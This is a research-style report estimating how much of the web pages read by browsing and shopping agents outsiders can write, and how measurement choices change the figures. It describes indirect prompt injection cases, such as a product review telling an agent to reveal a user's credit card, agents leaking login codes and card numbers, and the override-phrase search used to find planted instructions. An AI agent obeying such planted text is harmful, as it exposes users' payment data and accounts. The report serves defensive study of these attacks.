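# How much of what browsing and shopping agents read can be written by outsiders

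## What outsiders can write on a web page, and four ways to count it

A browsing agent is software that uses a language model to operate a web browser for someone. The person types a request, such as "find a quiet dishwasher under $600 and order it", and the agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, fills in forms and sometimes pays. Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome all work this way. A shopping agent does the same on shop and marketplace sites.

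Web pages rarely have a single author. On a large marketplace, a product page contains the platform's menus and prices, a seller's description, customers' reviews, and paid placements from competing sellers. Any of these sellers or customers can write a sentence aimed at the agent instead of the shopper. In this report, an *outsider* is anyone other than the user, the agent's maker and the owner of the site being visited. *Outsider-writable content* is the text, images and links that an outsider can put on a page without breaking into the site.

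### The agent loop

Browsing agents run in a loop, which *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) sets out in pseudocode. The code around the model, which engineers call the harness, observes the page and gives the model the user's goal, the history so far and the new observation. The model picks an action, and the harness performs it in the browser and adds both the observation and the action to the history. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the same cycle with screenshots. The model returns a batch of clicks or keystrokes, and the harness runs them in order and sends back a new screenshot, until the model asks for no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle by its common name, the "agent loop".

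The *observation* is what the model receives of a page at one step. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two main forms, which some agents combine. One is text that the harness derives from the page's code, or from the simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers. The harness numbers each element, and the model answers with a number, as in "click [1582]". The other is a picture, and the model answers by naming a point on the screen.

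The form of an observation affects what outsiders can slip in. A text observation may include material that no human visitor sees, whereas a screenshot holds only what the browser draws. The agent in *WebFovea* (2026) sees pages only as screenshots. At each step, its model gets the task, a description of the permitted actions, the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five most recent screenshots. So a review that has scrolled out of view stays in the model's input for several more steps, and anything the model wrote about it stays until the task ends.

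### Indirect prompt injection

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the loop as a formula. At step *t* the model's input is the history *h_t* = {*x*, *o_1*, *a_1*, …, *o_t*}, where *x* is the user's task, each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. The agent *A* then chooses the next action, *a_t* = *A*(*h_t*). The user's request and a stranger's product review are both in *h_t*, and the agent cannot reliably treat *x* as an order and the rest as information. Anyone who can write into an observation can therefore compete with the user for control of the next action. An attacker who never talks to the agent can place instructions in content it will read, intending to make it act against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

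In a shopping example from *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow on a site. Eve has posted a review of that bow containing an instruction to reply with the user's credit card details. She needed only the review form, not access to the site's code. Websites have long removed executable code from what visitors submit, but Iqbal points out that a plain sentence contains no code and so gets through. In an ordinary browser Eve's sentence does nothing, because text cannot send a request or submit a form, but an agent reading it can do both using the user's logged-in accounts.

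Wang and colleagues tested how often injected instructions succeed when the attacker can write only where real reviewers and sellers can, which means in reviews, the rating signals attached to them, and the product details that sellers supply. They ran two agent systems, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a working replica of an online shop. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of system and model. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since, so those rates may well be out of date. The weakness remains, though, and Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers cannot simply "solve" it and move on.

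### Who can write where, and at what price

Comments and forum posts are the most familiar kind of *user-generated content*, which is material the public writes on other people's sites. Posting is normally free once someone has an account, so the main cost of posting at scale is getting many accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past text-message verification. The global average was $0.08 at Meta, $0.10 at X and $0.12 at Amazon. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. Comments are also for sale, at around ten euros for 200, or five euro cents each, according to a 2022 estimate.

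Reviews can cost more. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* require a reviewer to have spent $50 on Amazon.com by credit or debit card in the past 12 months, so a new 12-cent account cannot review anything. An attacker who wanted the goods anyway pays nothing extra. The guidelines also forbid links to outside sites and reviews of a competitor's product, and Amazon may remove a review or decline to publish it. The same $50 rule applies to answering a customer's question. Asking a question is not listed as requiring the $50, so it is probably the cheapest way for a stranger to get text onto an Amazon product page, although anyone with a financial or personal tie to the brand or seller may not ask.

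Editing Wikipedia is free and doesn't require an account. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) report in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* that edits by logged-out people on the English Wikipedia now appear under an automatically generated name instead of the editor's internet address. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker, someone editing on a phone taps a pencil icon, gets a warning, chooses "Edit without logging in", makes the change and publishes it. Volunteers undo a great deal of vandalism, so an attacker can't be sure how long the text will stay up.

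Marketplace listings belong to a different group, *hosted-party content*, which businesses publish through someone else's platform. Amazon's *Pricing* lists two plans for sellers, $0.99 per item sold or $39.99 a month, plus a referral fee of 8% to 15% on each sale in most categories. On the per-item plan, a seller pays no selling fee for a listing that never sells, but still writes its title and description, which an agent comparing products can hardly avoid reading. Whether sellers should count as outsiders is arguable, since the shopper came for their goods.

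Outsiders can buy a *sponsored placement*, a listing or search result that appears because someone paid for the position. Amazon sets no minimum spend for sponsored ads, suggests that campaigns can start from $10, and charges only when a customer clicks. An outsider who only wants an agent to read the ad therefore pays nothing unless the agent clicks. Ads are screened more heavily than comments. Google verifies advertisers' identities and, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. It stopped over 99% of those ads before anyone saw them, but people could still have seen as many as about 83 million.

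*Embedded content* is whatever other companies' code places on a page, including many of the ads just described, booking widgets, chat boxes and social media posts. The company behind a widget can write there, and so can anyone who can write into that company's feed. Iqbal describes an honest company's script relaying an attacker's promotional note into a page. This channel has no price list, and the text is hard to trace afterwards. When another company's script writes into the main page, the browser treats the result as the site's own. Chrome's agent hides frames from origins unrelated to the task, but it doesn't hide text added this way.

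A search engine generally builds each result's title and snippet from the listed page's own title, description and text, so the owners of the listed pages write the results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) includes page titles and metadata fields among the places that can carry an injected instruction. To get text into the results, someone needs a domain name, hosting and a page that ranks. On the results page, all these owners are outsiders because the search engine owns the site. If the agent clicks a result, the owner of that page is no longer an outsider, even though they have changed nothing, because the agent is now on their site.

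### Four counts

The simplest measure is the *count by page*, the share of pages that contain at least some content that outsiders can write. A page with one small ad counts the same as a forum thread with a thousand replies.

The *count by element* is the share of page elements that outsiders wrote. A page element is one building block of the page's code, such as a heading, link, button or paragraph. Villa and Tan had a language model label the elements of several thousand pages as the work of a public user, a hosted party or an external embed, and attributed the rest to the site's developer. The drawback is that a "Buy" button and a 400-word review each count once.

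The *count by text* is the outsiders' share of the words on a page. Of the four counts, it comes closest to what a text-reading model takes in, but it leaves out images and includes paragraphs the agent never reaches.

The *count by task* is the share of tasks an agent cannot finish without reading outsider text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks in this way. An agent can filter a shop for pink shirts using only the site's own controls, but it must read the reviews to judge a product by them. The count does not measure exposure, since an ordinary agent filtering for pink shirts still receives the whole page, reviews included. It shows how much outsider text a defence could remove while still letting the agent finish the task. The paper's masking is one such defence, which replaces untrusted regions with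 labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page.

Researchers also disagree about who the outsiders are, which can change a figure as much as the choice of count. Piet and colleagues name commenters, reviewers, advertisers, sellers, forum users and people who file bug reports. Nikolić and colleagues distrust anything the site's owner cannot vouch for, including data that the owner fetched from elsewhere. Iqbal classifies each element by the company whose code wrote it and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. Under that rule, a customer review that the shop stores and serves itself belongs to the shop. So Iqbal's element count measures something rather different from Villa and Tan's.

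### Writable, written and hostile

An empty review box counts as writable, a review posted in it counts as written, and a review containing an instruction to send the buyer's address to a stranger counts as hostile. Discussions of agent security often switch between these categories, even though their counts are very different.

Hostile text is rare so far. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases of the "ignore previous instructions" type, and checked the matches by automatic grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections, contributors whose content the sites hosted, such as people posting job adverts, had written 17.6%, and ordinary users had written 1.8%. Outsiders had planted instructions on roughly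 two pages in a million. These counts are minimums because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording.

Many of the instructions were not attacks on users. Some operators wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to catch bots. Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and experiments by website authors, with only a few attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A low count of hostile pages shows only that few people have tried an attack. How many could try depends on how much of the page outsiders can write and how much they do write.

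The 80.6% figure raises doubts about a definition of outsiders that excludes site owners. Piet and colleagues defend the exclusion by arguing that an owner who attacked visitors would ruin the site's reputation. Nikolić and colleagues add that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly controlled by established organisations. Both arguments hold up fairly well for big shops. The operators' injections were on only 179 hosts, and more than half were in HTTP headers, technical data sent alongside a page that an agent working from page text or screenshots does not normally receive. The arguments hold up less well for small or fake sites. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers sent Comet to a fake Walmart store to buy an Apple Watch, and in some runs it filled in the saved card details and completed the purchase without asking. A count of outsider text would miss this attack because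 the attacker owned the site.

### An invented product page

The following page is invented, and so are its numbers. It sells headphones on a marketplace and contains 5,000 words.

| Who wrote it | Words | Share of the page |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1,700 | 34% |
| Seller | 800 | 16% |
| Reviewers | 1,800 | 36% |
| Question-askers | 300 | 6% |
| Advertisers | 400 | 8% |

If only members of the public count as outsiders, outsiders wrote 2,100 of the page's 5,000 words, or 42%. Including advertisers raises the total to 2,500 words, or 50%, and including the seller as well raises it to 3,300 words, or 66%.

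Suppose next that the page's code has 400 elements and that outsiders, including the seller, wrote 90 of them. Their share by element is 22.5%, about a third of their 66% share by text. The shares differ because the outsiders' elements, mostly paragraphs of reviews and descriptions, average about 37 words each. The platform's other 310 elements are mostly menu entries, filters, buttons and footer links, and average between five and six words.

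Counted by page, the share is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the only outsider text were a single question. Counted by task, the share depends on what the shopper asks for. An agent can put the black version in the basket using the platform's own buttons, but it has to read what buyers wrote to find out whether those who wear glasses find the headphones comfortable.

On the day the product went on sale, before anyone had reviewed it or asked about it, the same page had 2,900 words. The public's share by text was zero, and the seller and advertisers together had 41%. But the review form was already open, so the public could write just as much on this page as on the later one.

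## The case that almost every page is exposed

Security engineers have good reason to start by counting exposed pages. An agent usually receives a whole page, and an attacker needs only one sentence on it, so one small slot that outsiders can fill may be enough. Iqbal notes that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have already led deployed agents to leak users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. If nearly every page has such a slot, sorting pages into safe and unsafe is mostly wasted effort, and an agent's maker should expect hostile text everywhere.

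### Outside companies on nine pages in ten

Third parties appear on 92% of web pages. The median is 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular sites and 27 among the top million. These figures come from *Third Parties*, a chapter in the 2024 Web Almanac, a yearly study of HTTP Archive's web crawls.

A third party here means any domain, other than the one the visitor opened, that supplies part of the page, whether that part is an advert, a font or an invisible tracking script. The chapter counts only domains found on at least 50 pages. Ownership doesn't matter, so a large shop that keeps its own photographs on a second domain adds one to its tally. The count can also miss third parties, because some sites give a vendor's server an address under their own domain name, which makes the vendor look like the site itself. For this reason the chapter calls its results a lower bound.

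The 2025 edition of the Web Almanac's *Third Parties* uses a newer crawl, from July 2025, and a dataset of about 16.2 million websites. The share of pages with a third party slipped a little but stayed at 90% or above. The median number of third-party domains fell sharply at every level of popularity, even though the chapter had loosened its threshold from 50 pages to five, which alone should have raised the median. *Third Parties* suggests that vendors may have become harder to detect, and notes that the crawler doesn't scroll or click, so it misses whatever loads late. The median number of third-party requests rose to 129 per desktop page in the top thousand sites, 15 more than the year before. The earlier figure of 92% of pages has therefore held up well, but the median of 66 domains is probably out of date.

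Many of these companies load content from other companies. For example, a news site might load a widget company's script, which then fetches an advert from another firm that the news site may never have heard of. Ikram, Masood and colleagues (2019), in *The Chain of Implicit Trust*, loaded the main pages of the 200,000 most popular sites in Alexa's ranking and used the browser's requests to trace which company had fetched what. On 49.7% of the sites, at least one outside company had loaded content from another. This is the source of the common claim that about half of websites render content they did not load themselves. The crawl dates from 2018, but the median chain of requests in the 2025 Almanac was still three steps long.

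Their finding that 91% of the sites loaded JavaScript from an outside company is stronger evidence for the view that exposure is universal. A script that a site includes in its page can add or change any text there. The company behind the script is not the site's owner, and it doesn't have to break in, because the owner chose to load the script. On a strict reading of "outsider", outsiders can write anywhere on about nine sites in ten. On the 1,270 pages that Iqbal examined, the browser recorded the site itself as the source of most of the elements that third parties had made.

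Ikram and colleagues checked the third-party domains with VirusTotal, which pools verdicts from more than 68 security tools, and called a domain suspicious if at least ten tools flagged it. Only 1.2% of the domains met that bar, but 73% of the sites loaded something from at least one of them. The suspicious behavior ranged from sending private data over an unencrypted connection to spreading malware.

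### Comments, forums and reviews

The third-party figures leave out most of what the public writes. Reviews that a shop keeps on its own server count as the shop's own content, so they add nothing to the 92%. A forum with no outside code would be counted among the 8% of pages that seem unexposed, although strangers wrote nearly all of it. Counting such sites as exposed would bring the share closer to 100%.

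It is hard to say how much of the web outsiders can write on, because there seems to be no good web-wide count of sites with comment sections, forums or review widgets, and the available evidence is piecemeal and old. *Who is Addressed in this Comment?* (2018) reports that readers of Spiegel Online, a German news site, posted more than a million comments a year between 2011 and 2015. Readers could comment on 32.8% of its articles. Discussions averaged 66 comments and comments averaged 69 words, so a typical discussion had about 4,550 words of readers' text, compared with 457 words in the average article.

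About two-thirds of the articles had no comment section. On the rest, readers wrote on average ten times as much as the journalist, though a few very busy discussions may account for much of that. If one news site is this uneven, we would learn little about any given page by counting the sites that have comment sections somewhere.

### Paid articles on news sites

News sites also carry advertising that imitates journalism. For *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) picked 450 news sites from SimilarWeb's rankings for 59 countries, some tiny and some with billions of visits a month. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they visited each site's home page and five randomly chosen inner pages, five times each from two EU countries and the United States. They collected and followed 186,124 distinct ad links.

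The researchers looked for "problematic advertorials", which are ads that pose as articles and show signs of deception. Their software flagged a landing page only if it had typical advertorial features, such as testimonials or a legal disclaimer, and a classifier trained on signals from 19 security and analytics services rated its domain suspicious. Between 34.7% and 36.6% of the news sites served at least one ad leading to such a page, depending on where the visit came from. Across all three locations, 193 of the 450 sites (43%) did, including The Guardian, Euronews and CNN. In a hand check of 731 landing pages, the software produced no false positives but found only about 60% of the real cases, so the true share is probably higher.

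These numbers cover paid articles that sit on the advertiser's own domain, with only a linked headline and picture on the news site. Papadogiannakis and colleagues deliberately left out paid pieces that an outlet runs among its own stories, and I know of no comparable count for those.

An agent that reads the news page reads one short headline from an outsider. If it clicks the headline, it reads the full sales pitch, written by the owner of the linked site.

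### Owners who plant instructions

An agent on the open web will encounter dishonest site owners as well as honest ones. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that ads on news sites led to 302 advertorial domains, and some of the pages had fake Facebook-style comment threads. An agent that trusted site owners but not commenters would misjudge such a page, because the owner wrote the comments.

The planted instructions that researchers have found so far also point to owners. In the Common Crawl search by Khodayari and colleagues, site operators had written about four in five. Their wider collection adds finds from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and it has 15,387 instructions in all. They sat in these places:

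| Place | Instructions | Share | Does a browser display it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | No |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 30% | Sometimes |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% | No |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% | No |
| Metadata, such as the page's title and description | 221 | 1% | Not in the page itself |

About 70% of the instructions were therefore in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The extra sources supplied 3,312 of the instructions. Even if all of those were in undisplayed parts, the share in Common Crawl alone would be about 62%.

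A visitor with a comment box usually can't write in any of these places, because the operator sets the headers and the site's software writes the structured data and the metadata. An exception is a marketplace that copies a seller's title into its structured data, which lets the seller write there too. Of the instructions in ordinary page elements, only 236 were visible when the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026. Another 2,703 were present but concealed, often because the text matched its background or another element covered it, and most of the rest had gone. Commenters seldom control the colour of their text, so the concealment also looks like the work of people who run sites.

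Site owners do plant instructions, but it is less clear whether they aim them at users. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, giving some more than one label. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, nearly all by trying to make a model produce garbage. In addition, 4,093 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose bots. Only 13, on ten hosts, tried to extract secrets. Crawlers and scrapers were the main targets. Google's scan also found a page that lured AI readers to a second page whose text never stops loading, and a few sites with commands meant to delete every file on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work.

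Hidden text can still reach an agent if the harness strips a page to plain text. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different planted instructions. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on the page's full code, probably because stripping the code removes the signs that the text was hidden. Some of the smaller models also failed on the full code because it was too long for them, which makes the second rate misleadingly low. Summarising is much simpler than shopping, so neither rate is much evidence about agents that can spend money.

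### Whether most visits go to honest owners

The reply is that agents will mostly visit established sites whose owners have a reputation to lose. Iqbal excludes attackers who control the site itself. Treating them separately makes some sense, because a fake shop can steal a card number with an ordinary checkout page and needs an injected instruction only to get at things outside the shop, such as the user's email.

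The figure of 3,000 domains for half of all traffic is an estimate by Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, from SimilarWeb's visit data for August to October 2023. The data covered 254,661 domains, and Xavier extended them to all 354 million registered domains with a fitted curve:

*V*(*p*) = 4.1 × 10¹¹ × *p*^(−1.19)

Here *V* is a domain's monthly visits and *p* is its rank. The number of domains that hold half the traffic depends heavily on the exponent. With −1.19, visits fall fast enough that the long tail adds little, and 2,938 domains get half the total. When Xavier refitted the curve to different stretches of the ranking, the exponent ranged from −1.52 to −0.83, and the number of domains ranged from 1,342 to 62,621. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it implies that even the least visited domain in the world gets 341 visits a month. A fair estimate is about 3,000 domains,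 possibly several times more.

Khodayari and colleagues' results give the reply some support. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. A rough calculation from Xavier's curve gives domains in that band about 11% of visits, though the two studies rank domains differently. Shopping sites had raised rates even at some of the more popular ranks, which is a particular concern for shopping agents.

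Concentration doesn't necessarily make browsing safe, because the places where people spend their time are largely places where strangers write. Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, found that ten platforms took about half of desktop browsing time, with Gmail first at 16.4%. According to PPC Land, the data came from 4,608 US adults between June 2024 and December 2025, and social media and email each took about a quarter of the time. Even if Google is an honest owner of Gmail, an inbox is almost entirely other people's writing. SparkToro's *New Research* found a similar pattern worldwide in January 2026, when search and social sites got nearly half of all visits to the 5,000 biggest domains.

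All of these figures also describe people rather than agents. Someone shopping by hand might check two familiar shops. An agent told to find the lowest price could open twenty, and the cheapest offer may well be on a site its user has never heard of. If agents shop like that, they will spend more time in the tail than Xavier's numbers suggest, but none of these studies measured it.

### A third party without any words

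The main weakness in the case is that its best-known number measures whether third parties are present on a page, not whether the agent reads anything they wrote. In the 2025 Almanac, nine of the ten most common third-party domains belong to Google, among them a font library, a tag manager and an analytics service. A page that uses all three may contain no text from them.

Ikram and colleagues sorted by type the files that sites requested directly from outside companies. Images made up 34.4%, scripts 30.6%, and fonts and style sheets 7.8%. Only 16.0% fell in the class that includes web pages, plain text, and data that scripts pass to each other. An agent working from screenshots could read words inside an image, such as a banner ad, but an agent working from text would mostly miss them unless the site had supplied a caption.

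The argument from scripts is harder to dismiss, because a script can write text into the page. Ikram and colleagues found google-analytics.com on 68.3% of popular sites, so in principle Google could have inserted instructions into those sites' pages. But Google has at least as much reason to behave well as the owner of a big shop, so anyone who trusts established site owners has little reason to distrust Google. An outsider would have to break into Google to use its script this way.

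Ad networks and social widgets are different because their purpose is to show other people's content. Google's ad domain doubleclick.net was on 46.4% of sites in the 2018 crawl, and facebook.com was on 21% of pages in 2025, though much of the Facebook code is probably for tracking and doesn't show posts. Based on these figures, the share of pages where embedded code could show a stranger's words may be closer to half than to nine-tenths. That is a guess from old data, and it leaves out the reviews and comments that sites store themselves. It also doesn't measure how much a stranger could write on each page, and an ad slot may hold only one picture and a five-word slogan.

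## The case that outsiders write a minority of each page

A page with one short advert counts as exposed, so counting elements gives a better idea of how much outsiders write than counting exposed pages does. If their share is small, a defence could hide it from the agent and leave most of the page in place.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) names two places on honest sites where injected instructions can appear: content from other companies in frames (separate documents displayed inside a page), and user-generated content such as reviews. Two studies from 2026 counted elements, and each mainly covers one kind of outsider. Outsiders are a minority in both. They account for 22.7% of elements in Iqbal's count, which mostly covers other companies, and roughly 2% by Villa and Tan's totals, which mostly cover users and sellers.

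### Tracing elements to scripts

A browser tracks which domain each document came from, but not which script wrote each part of it. In one of Iqbal's records, an advertiser's script had created a "Buy Now" button inside the site's own document, and the browser attributed the button to the site.

From browser data alone, a researcher can attribute an element to a third party only if it sits in a frame from another domain or loads a file, such as an image or a script, from another domain.

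Iqbal filled the gap with a recorder that runs in the browser before any of the page's own code. It wraps the functions that scripts use to build pages, including those that create an element, insert it or set its text. When a script calls one, the recorder reads the call stack, the browser's running list of which code called which, and notes the address of the nearest script. If that script's domain differs from the site's, the element counts as third-party. Code that scripts generate as they run has no address, so the recorder gives it an artificial one that leads back to the script that produced it. Elements that come straight from the site's own HTML count as the site's unless they load something from another domain or a third party later changes them.

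Iqbal tested the recorder on 24 purpose-built cases with known authors, and it got all of them right. On live pages it failed to identify the script behind 1.58% of the elements that scripts had created or changed, and Iqbal treated those elements as untrusted.

For the main crawl, Iqbal sorted the 50,000 most popular sites into 15 topics and drew 100 sites at random from each, or took all the sites in two topics that had fewer than 100. The crawler opened each site's landing page in September 2026, waited eight seconds for adverts and widgets to load, and then captured the page. It got a usable page from 1,270 of the 1,386 sites.

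On average, third parties accounted for 22.7% of a page's elements, compared with 10.0% under the browser's own attribution. Most of the difference came from elements that third-party scripts created in the site's own document. Third-party scripts also changed elements that the site had made on 65.8% of the pages.

With all the pages pooled, the browser's attribution missed 58.7% of the third-party elements. Pages with many third-party elements weigh heavily in that figure, and the average page had a lower miss rate of 46.7%. Even at the lower rate, an agent that hides only unrelated frames, as Chrome's does, would receive a lot of third-party material under the site's name. On 41.4% of the pages, the browser credited at least one third-party text field to the site.

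Mislabelling a single element can let some attacks through. When Nikolić and colleagues tested their masking defence with one attacker-written text deliberately marked as trusted, attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, succeeded 6% of the time. The rate was 0% when every label was right and 17% with no defence.

### Differences between kinds of site

Iqbal's averages for the 15 topics are as follows.

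| Topic | Pages | Third-party share, browser's attribution | Third-party share, with the recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94 | 18.3% | 34.3% |
| Sports | 96 | 10.6% | 28.4% |
| Games | 90 | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| Arts | 93 | 12.3% | 25.6% |
| Reference | 86 | 10.1% | 24.9% |
| Home | 92 | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| Business | 98 | 7.6% | 22.4% |
| Computers | 88 | 11.6% | 22.4% |
| Shopping | 95 | 8.3% | 22.3% |
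| Kids and teens | 19 | 15.9% | 21.3% |
| Health | 90 | 8.8% | 19.7% |
| Recreation | 91 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Adult | 62 | 5.6% | 16.5% |
| Science | 86 | 6.2% | 14.9% |
| Society | 90 | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| All | 1,270 | 10.0% | 22.7% |

The third-party share was well below half in every topic. It was highest on news sites, probably because they carry so much advertising. On news pages, 43% of third-party elements were inside frames. Shopping sites were about average, but the browser's attribution identified little more than a third of their third-party share, partly because other companies' scripts often build content directly into shop pages.

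These are averages, so a few pages in any topic could still be mostly third-party content. The overall figure also gives nearly every topic the same weight, regardless of traffic. An agent that mostly reads news sites would see a share above 22.7%, while one that mostly reads government or religious sites would probably see a lower share.

### What the 22.7% contains

Many of the elements in Iqbal's count contain no text written by outsiders. On average, 26.4% of a page's third-party elements were inside frames, third-party scripts had created another 36.4% in the main document, and 10.3% were the site's own elements that a third party had changed. The remaining quarter or so must be elements that the site created but that load a file from another domain, such as a picture or a tracking script.

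Only the first two groups are likely to contain whole passages by an outsider. Together they make up about 63% of the third-party elements, or roughly 14% of all elements on a page. The 14% figure is rough because it multiplies two averages, and some elements in those groups also contain no text.

A "change" in the third group may not alter any text. For example, an analytics company's script might attach a listener, a piece of code that waits for an event such as a click, to a shop's "Add to basket" button. The button then counts toward the third-party total even though its label is the same as before.

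The method also wrongly counts a site's own second domain as a third party. For example, travel-assets.com belongs to the holiday-rental site Vrbo. If a site keeps its page-building scripts on such a domain, everything they build counts as written by outsiders. This seems fairly common. An agent's plan involved a third-party element in 112 test tasks, and in 22 of these the element came from the site's own second domain. In another 58 it came from a consent manager, the company that supplies the cookie dialog.

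Other features of the method lower the count. It leaves out the reviews and comments that sites store themselves. Iqbal also gives the example of a comparison site whose own script fetches and displays quotes from several insurers. The insurers wrote the quotes, but the recorder would attribute them to the comparison site.

The crawl also covered only landing pages, and the crawler didn't browse them as an agent would. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared an AI agent with an ordinary crawler on the same 11,435 addresses. The agent's visits recorded 6.00 tracking organisations per page and the crawler's 4.01. The gap remained when the comparison excluded pages that had blocked either visitor. A passive crawl therefore probably misses some third parties, but trackers rarely display text, so the gap doesn't show that agents read 50% more outsider content. However, the Web Almanac found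 that home pages are about 46% heavier than inner pages, and some of that extra weight may be third-party material that an agent would not encounter on inner pages.

### Labelling authors from a page's code

Villa and Tan used a language model to label each element of a saved page by who wrote it. They refined the model's instructions by hand, checking its labels against pages they had reviewed themselves.

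Half of their 5,664 pages came from Common Crawl, one from each of 2,832 popular domains. The other half came from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of more than 2,000 recorded browsing tasks on 137 real websites. *Region4Web* (2026) explains that each recorded step has a saved copy of the page as it was at that moment, so these are pages that people visited while trying to get something done.

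The model found 90,408 outsider elements, 24,992 on the crawled pages and 65,416 on the browsing pages. Dividing each set's total by 2,832 gives about 9 per crawled page and 23 per browsing page. Villa and Tan give only the totals, not how many pages had any outsider elements, so an average of 9 could mean a handful on nearly every page, or hundreds on a few forum threads and none elsewhere.

To turn these averages into shares, we divide them by the number of elements on a page. The median mobile page had 594 elements in HTTP Archive's *Markup* (2024), and 9 out of 594 is about 1.5%. Page sizes varied widely, with a tenth of pages having 180 elements or fewer and another tenth having at least 1,716. For the browsing pages, *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024) gives an average of over 1,000 elements, so 23 is at most about 2.3%. Both shares are rough because the page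 sizes come from other samples.

### Reasons to doubt the 2%

The low figure may partly reflect how Villa and Tan counted. They counted "untrusted paths", each a chain of elements from the top of the page's code down to something an outsider wrote. Some paths end at a single line of text, but others end at a region that may contain several elements. If the model flagged a whole review as one region, the reviewer's name, the date and the paragraphs might have counted as one path. The true number of outsider elements could then be several times higher.

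Common Crawl generally stores the code that a server sends, before any scripts have run, so its pages lack comments and adverts that load later. That would explain some of the gap between 9 and 23, though the browsing pages also come from a different mix of sites.

Mistakes by the labelling model are a less likely explanation. Villa and Tan give no error rate for their corpus, but Nikolić and colleagues ran a similar test. They removed all the text from pages on three sites, replaced it with placeholders that gave only its length, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out from the page's structure which parts outsiders had written. They then compared its answers with their own labels, grouping elements by type:

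| Site | Both flagged | Only the model flagged | Only the researchers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% |

The model overcounted more often than it undercounted. On Booking.com, it flagged 94 types for every 84 the researchers flagged, an overcount of about 12%, and GitLab's overcount was similar. If Villa and Tan's model made errors of this size, their 23 elements per page might be 20 or 26, which is still very few compared with a thousand. Three sites are a small test, though, and Booking.com and Reddit have much more regular layouts than the average small shop.

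Villa and Tan also tested how the outsider material was arranged. Only 1,086 of the 90,408 paths, or 1.2%, had anything beneath them that an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, a marker of outsider content, such as a "Reviews" heading, appeared in the code before the clickable part. Of the 94 exceptions, 79 were ordinary links and 15 were buttons, input fields and similar controls. On this evidence, outsiders' writing is mostly plain text in clearly marked parts of the page, which would help a defence that removes those parts.

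Iqbal's pages are less reassuring, with 206,514 clickable third-party elements, or about 163 per page. Much of the difference comes from the kinds of content involved. Companies make adverts and widgets to be clicked, whereas a review is usually just text. Common Crawl copies also normally lack the adverts that would have loaded into a page's frames.

### Two definitions of an outsider

The studies can both be right because they classify the same content differently.

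| Content on a page | Iqbal | Villa and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Review that the shop stores itself | Site's own | Public user |
| Seller's description on a marketplace | Site's own | Hosted party |
| Advert in another company's frame | Third party | External embed |
| Text that a vendor's script writes into the main page | Third party | External embed, if the code shows signs of it |
| Photo from the site's second domain | Third party | Site's own, if the model recognises it |

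Iqbal criticises labels like Villa and Tan's because a model has to infer them from clues in the code. If a vendor's script writes a paragraph with no telltale name or heading, the model will probably take it for the site's own. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help with the first two rows, because a record of which script wrote an element can't show that a customer typed the words. On a shopping site, those words may be most of what an agent reads.

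Nikolić and colleagues use the widest of the three definitions. It covers the reviews and seller descriptions that Iqbal leaves out, as well as the insurers' quotes on the comparison site. On a Booking.com search page, they counted the hotels' names, descriptions and photos as untrusted, which left mainly the platform's own menus, filters and buttons. They say that 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to mark every untrusted region on the three sites they labelled by hand, so outsiders' content sat in a few kinds of place. But a single rule can cover every hotel on the page, so a small number of rules doesn't mean that outsiders write little of it.

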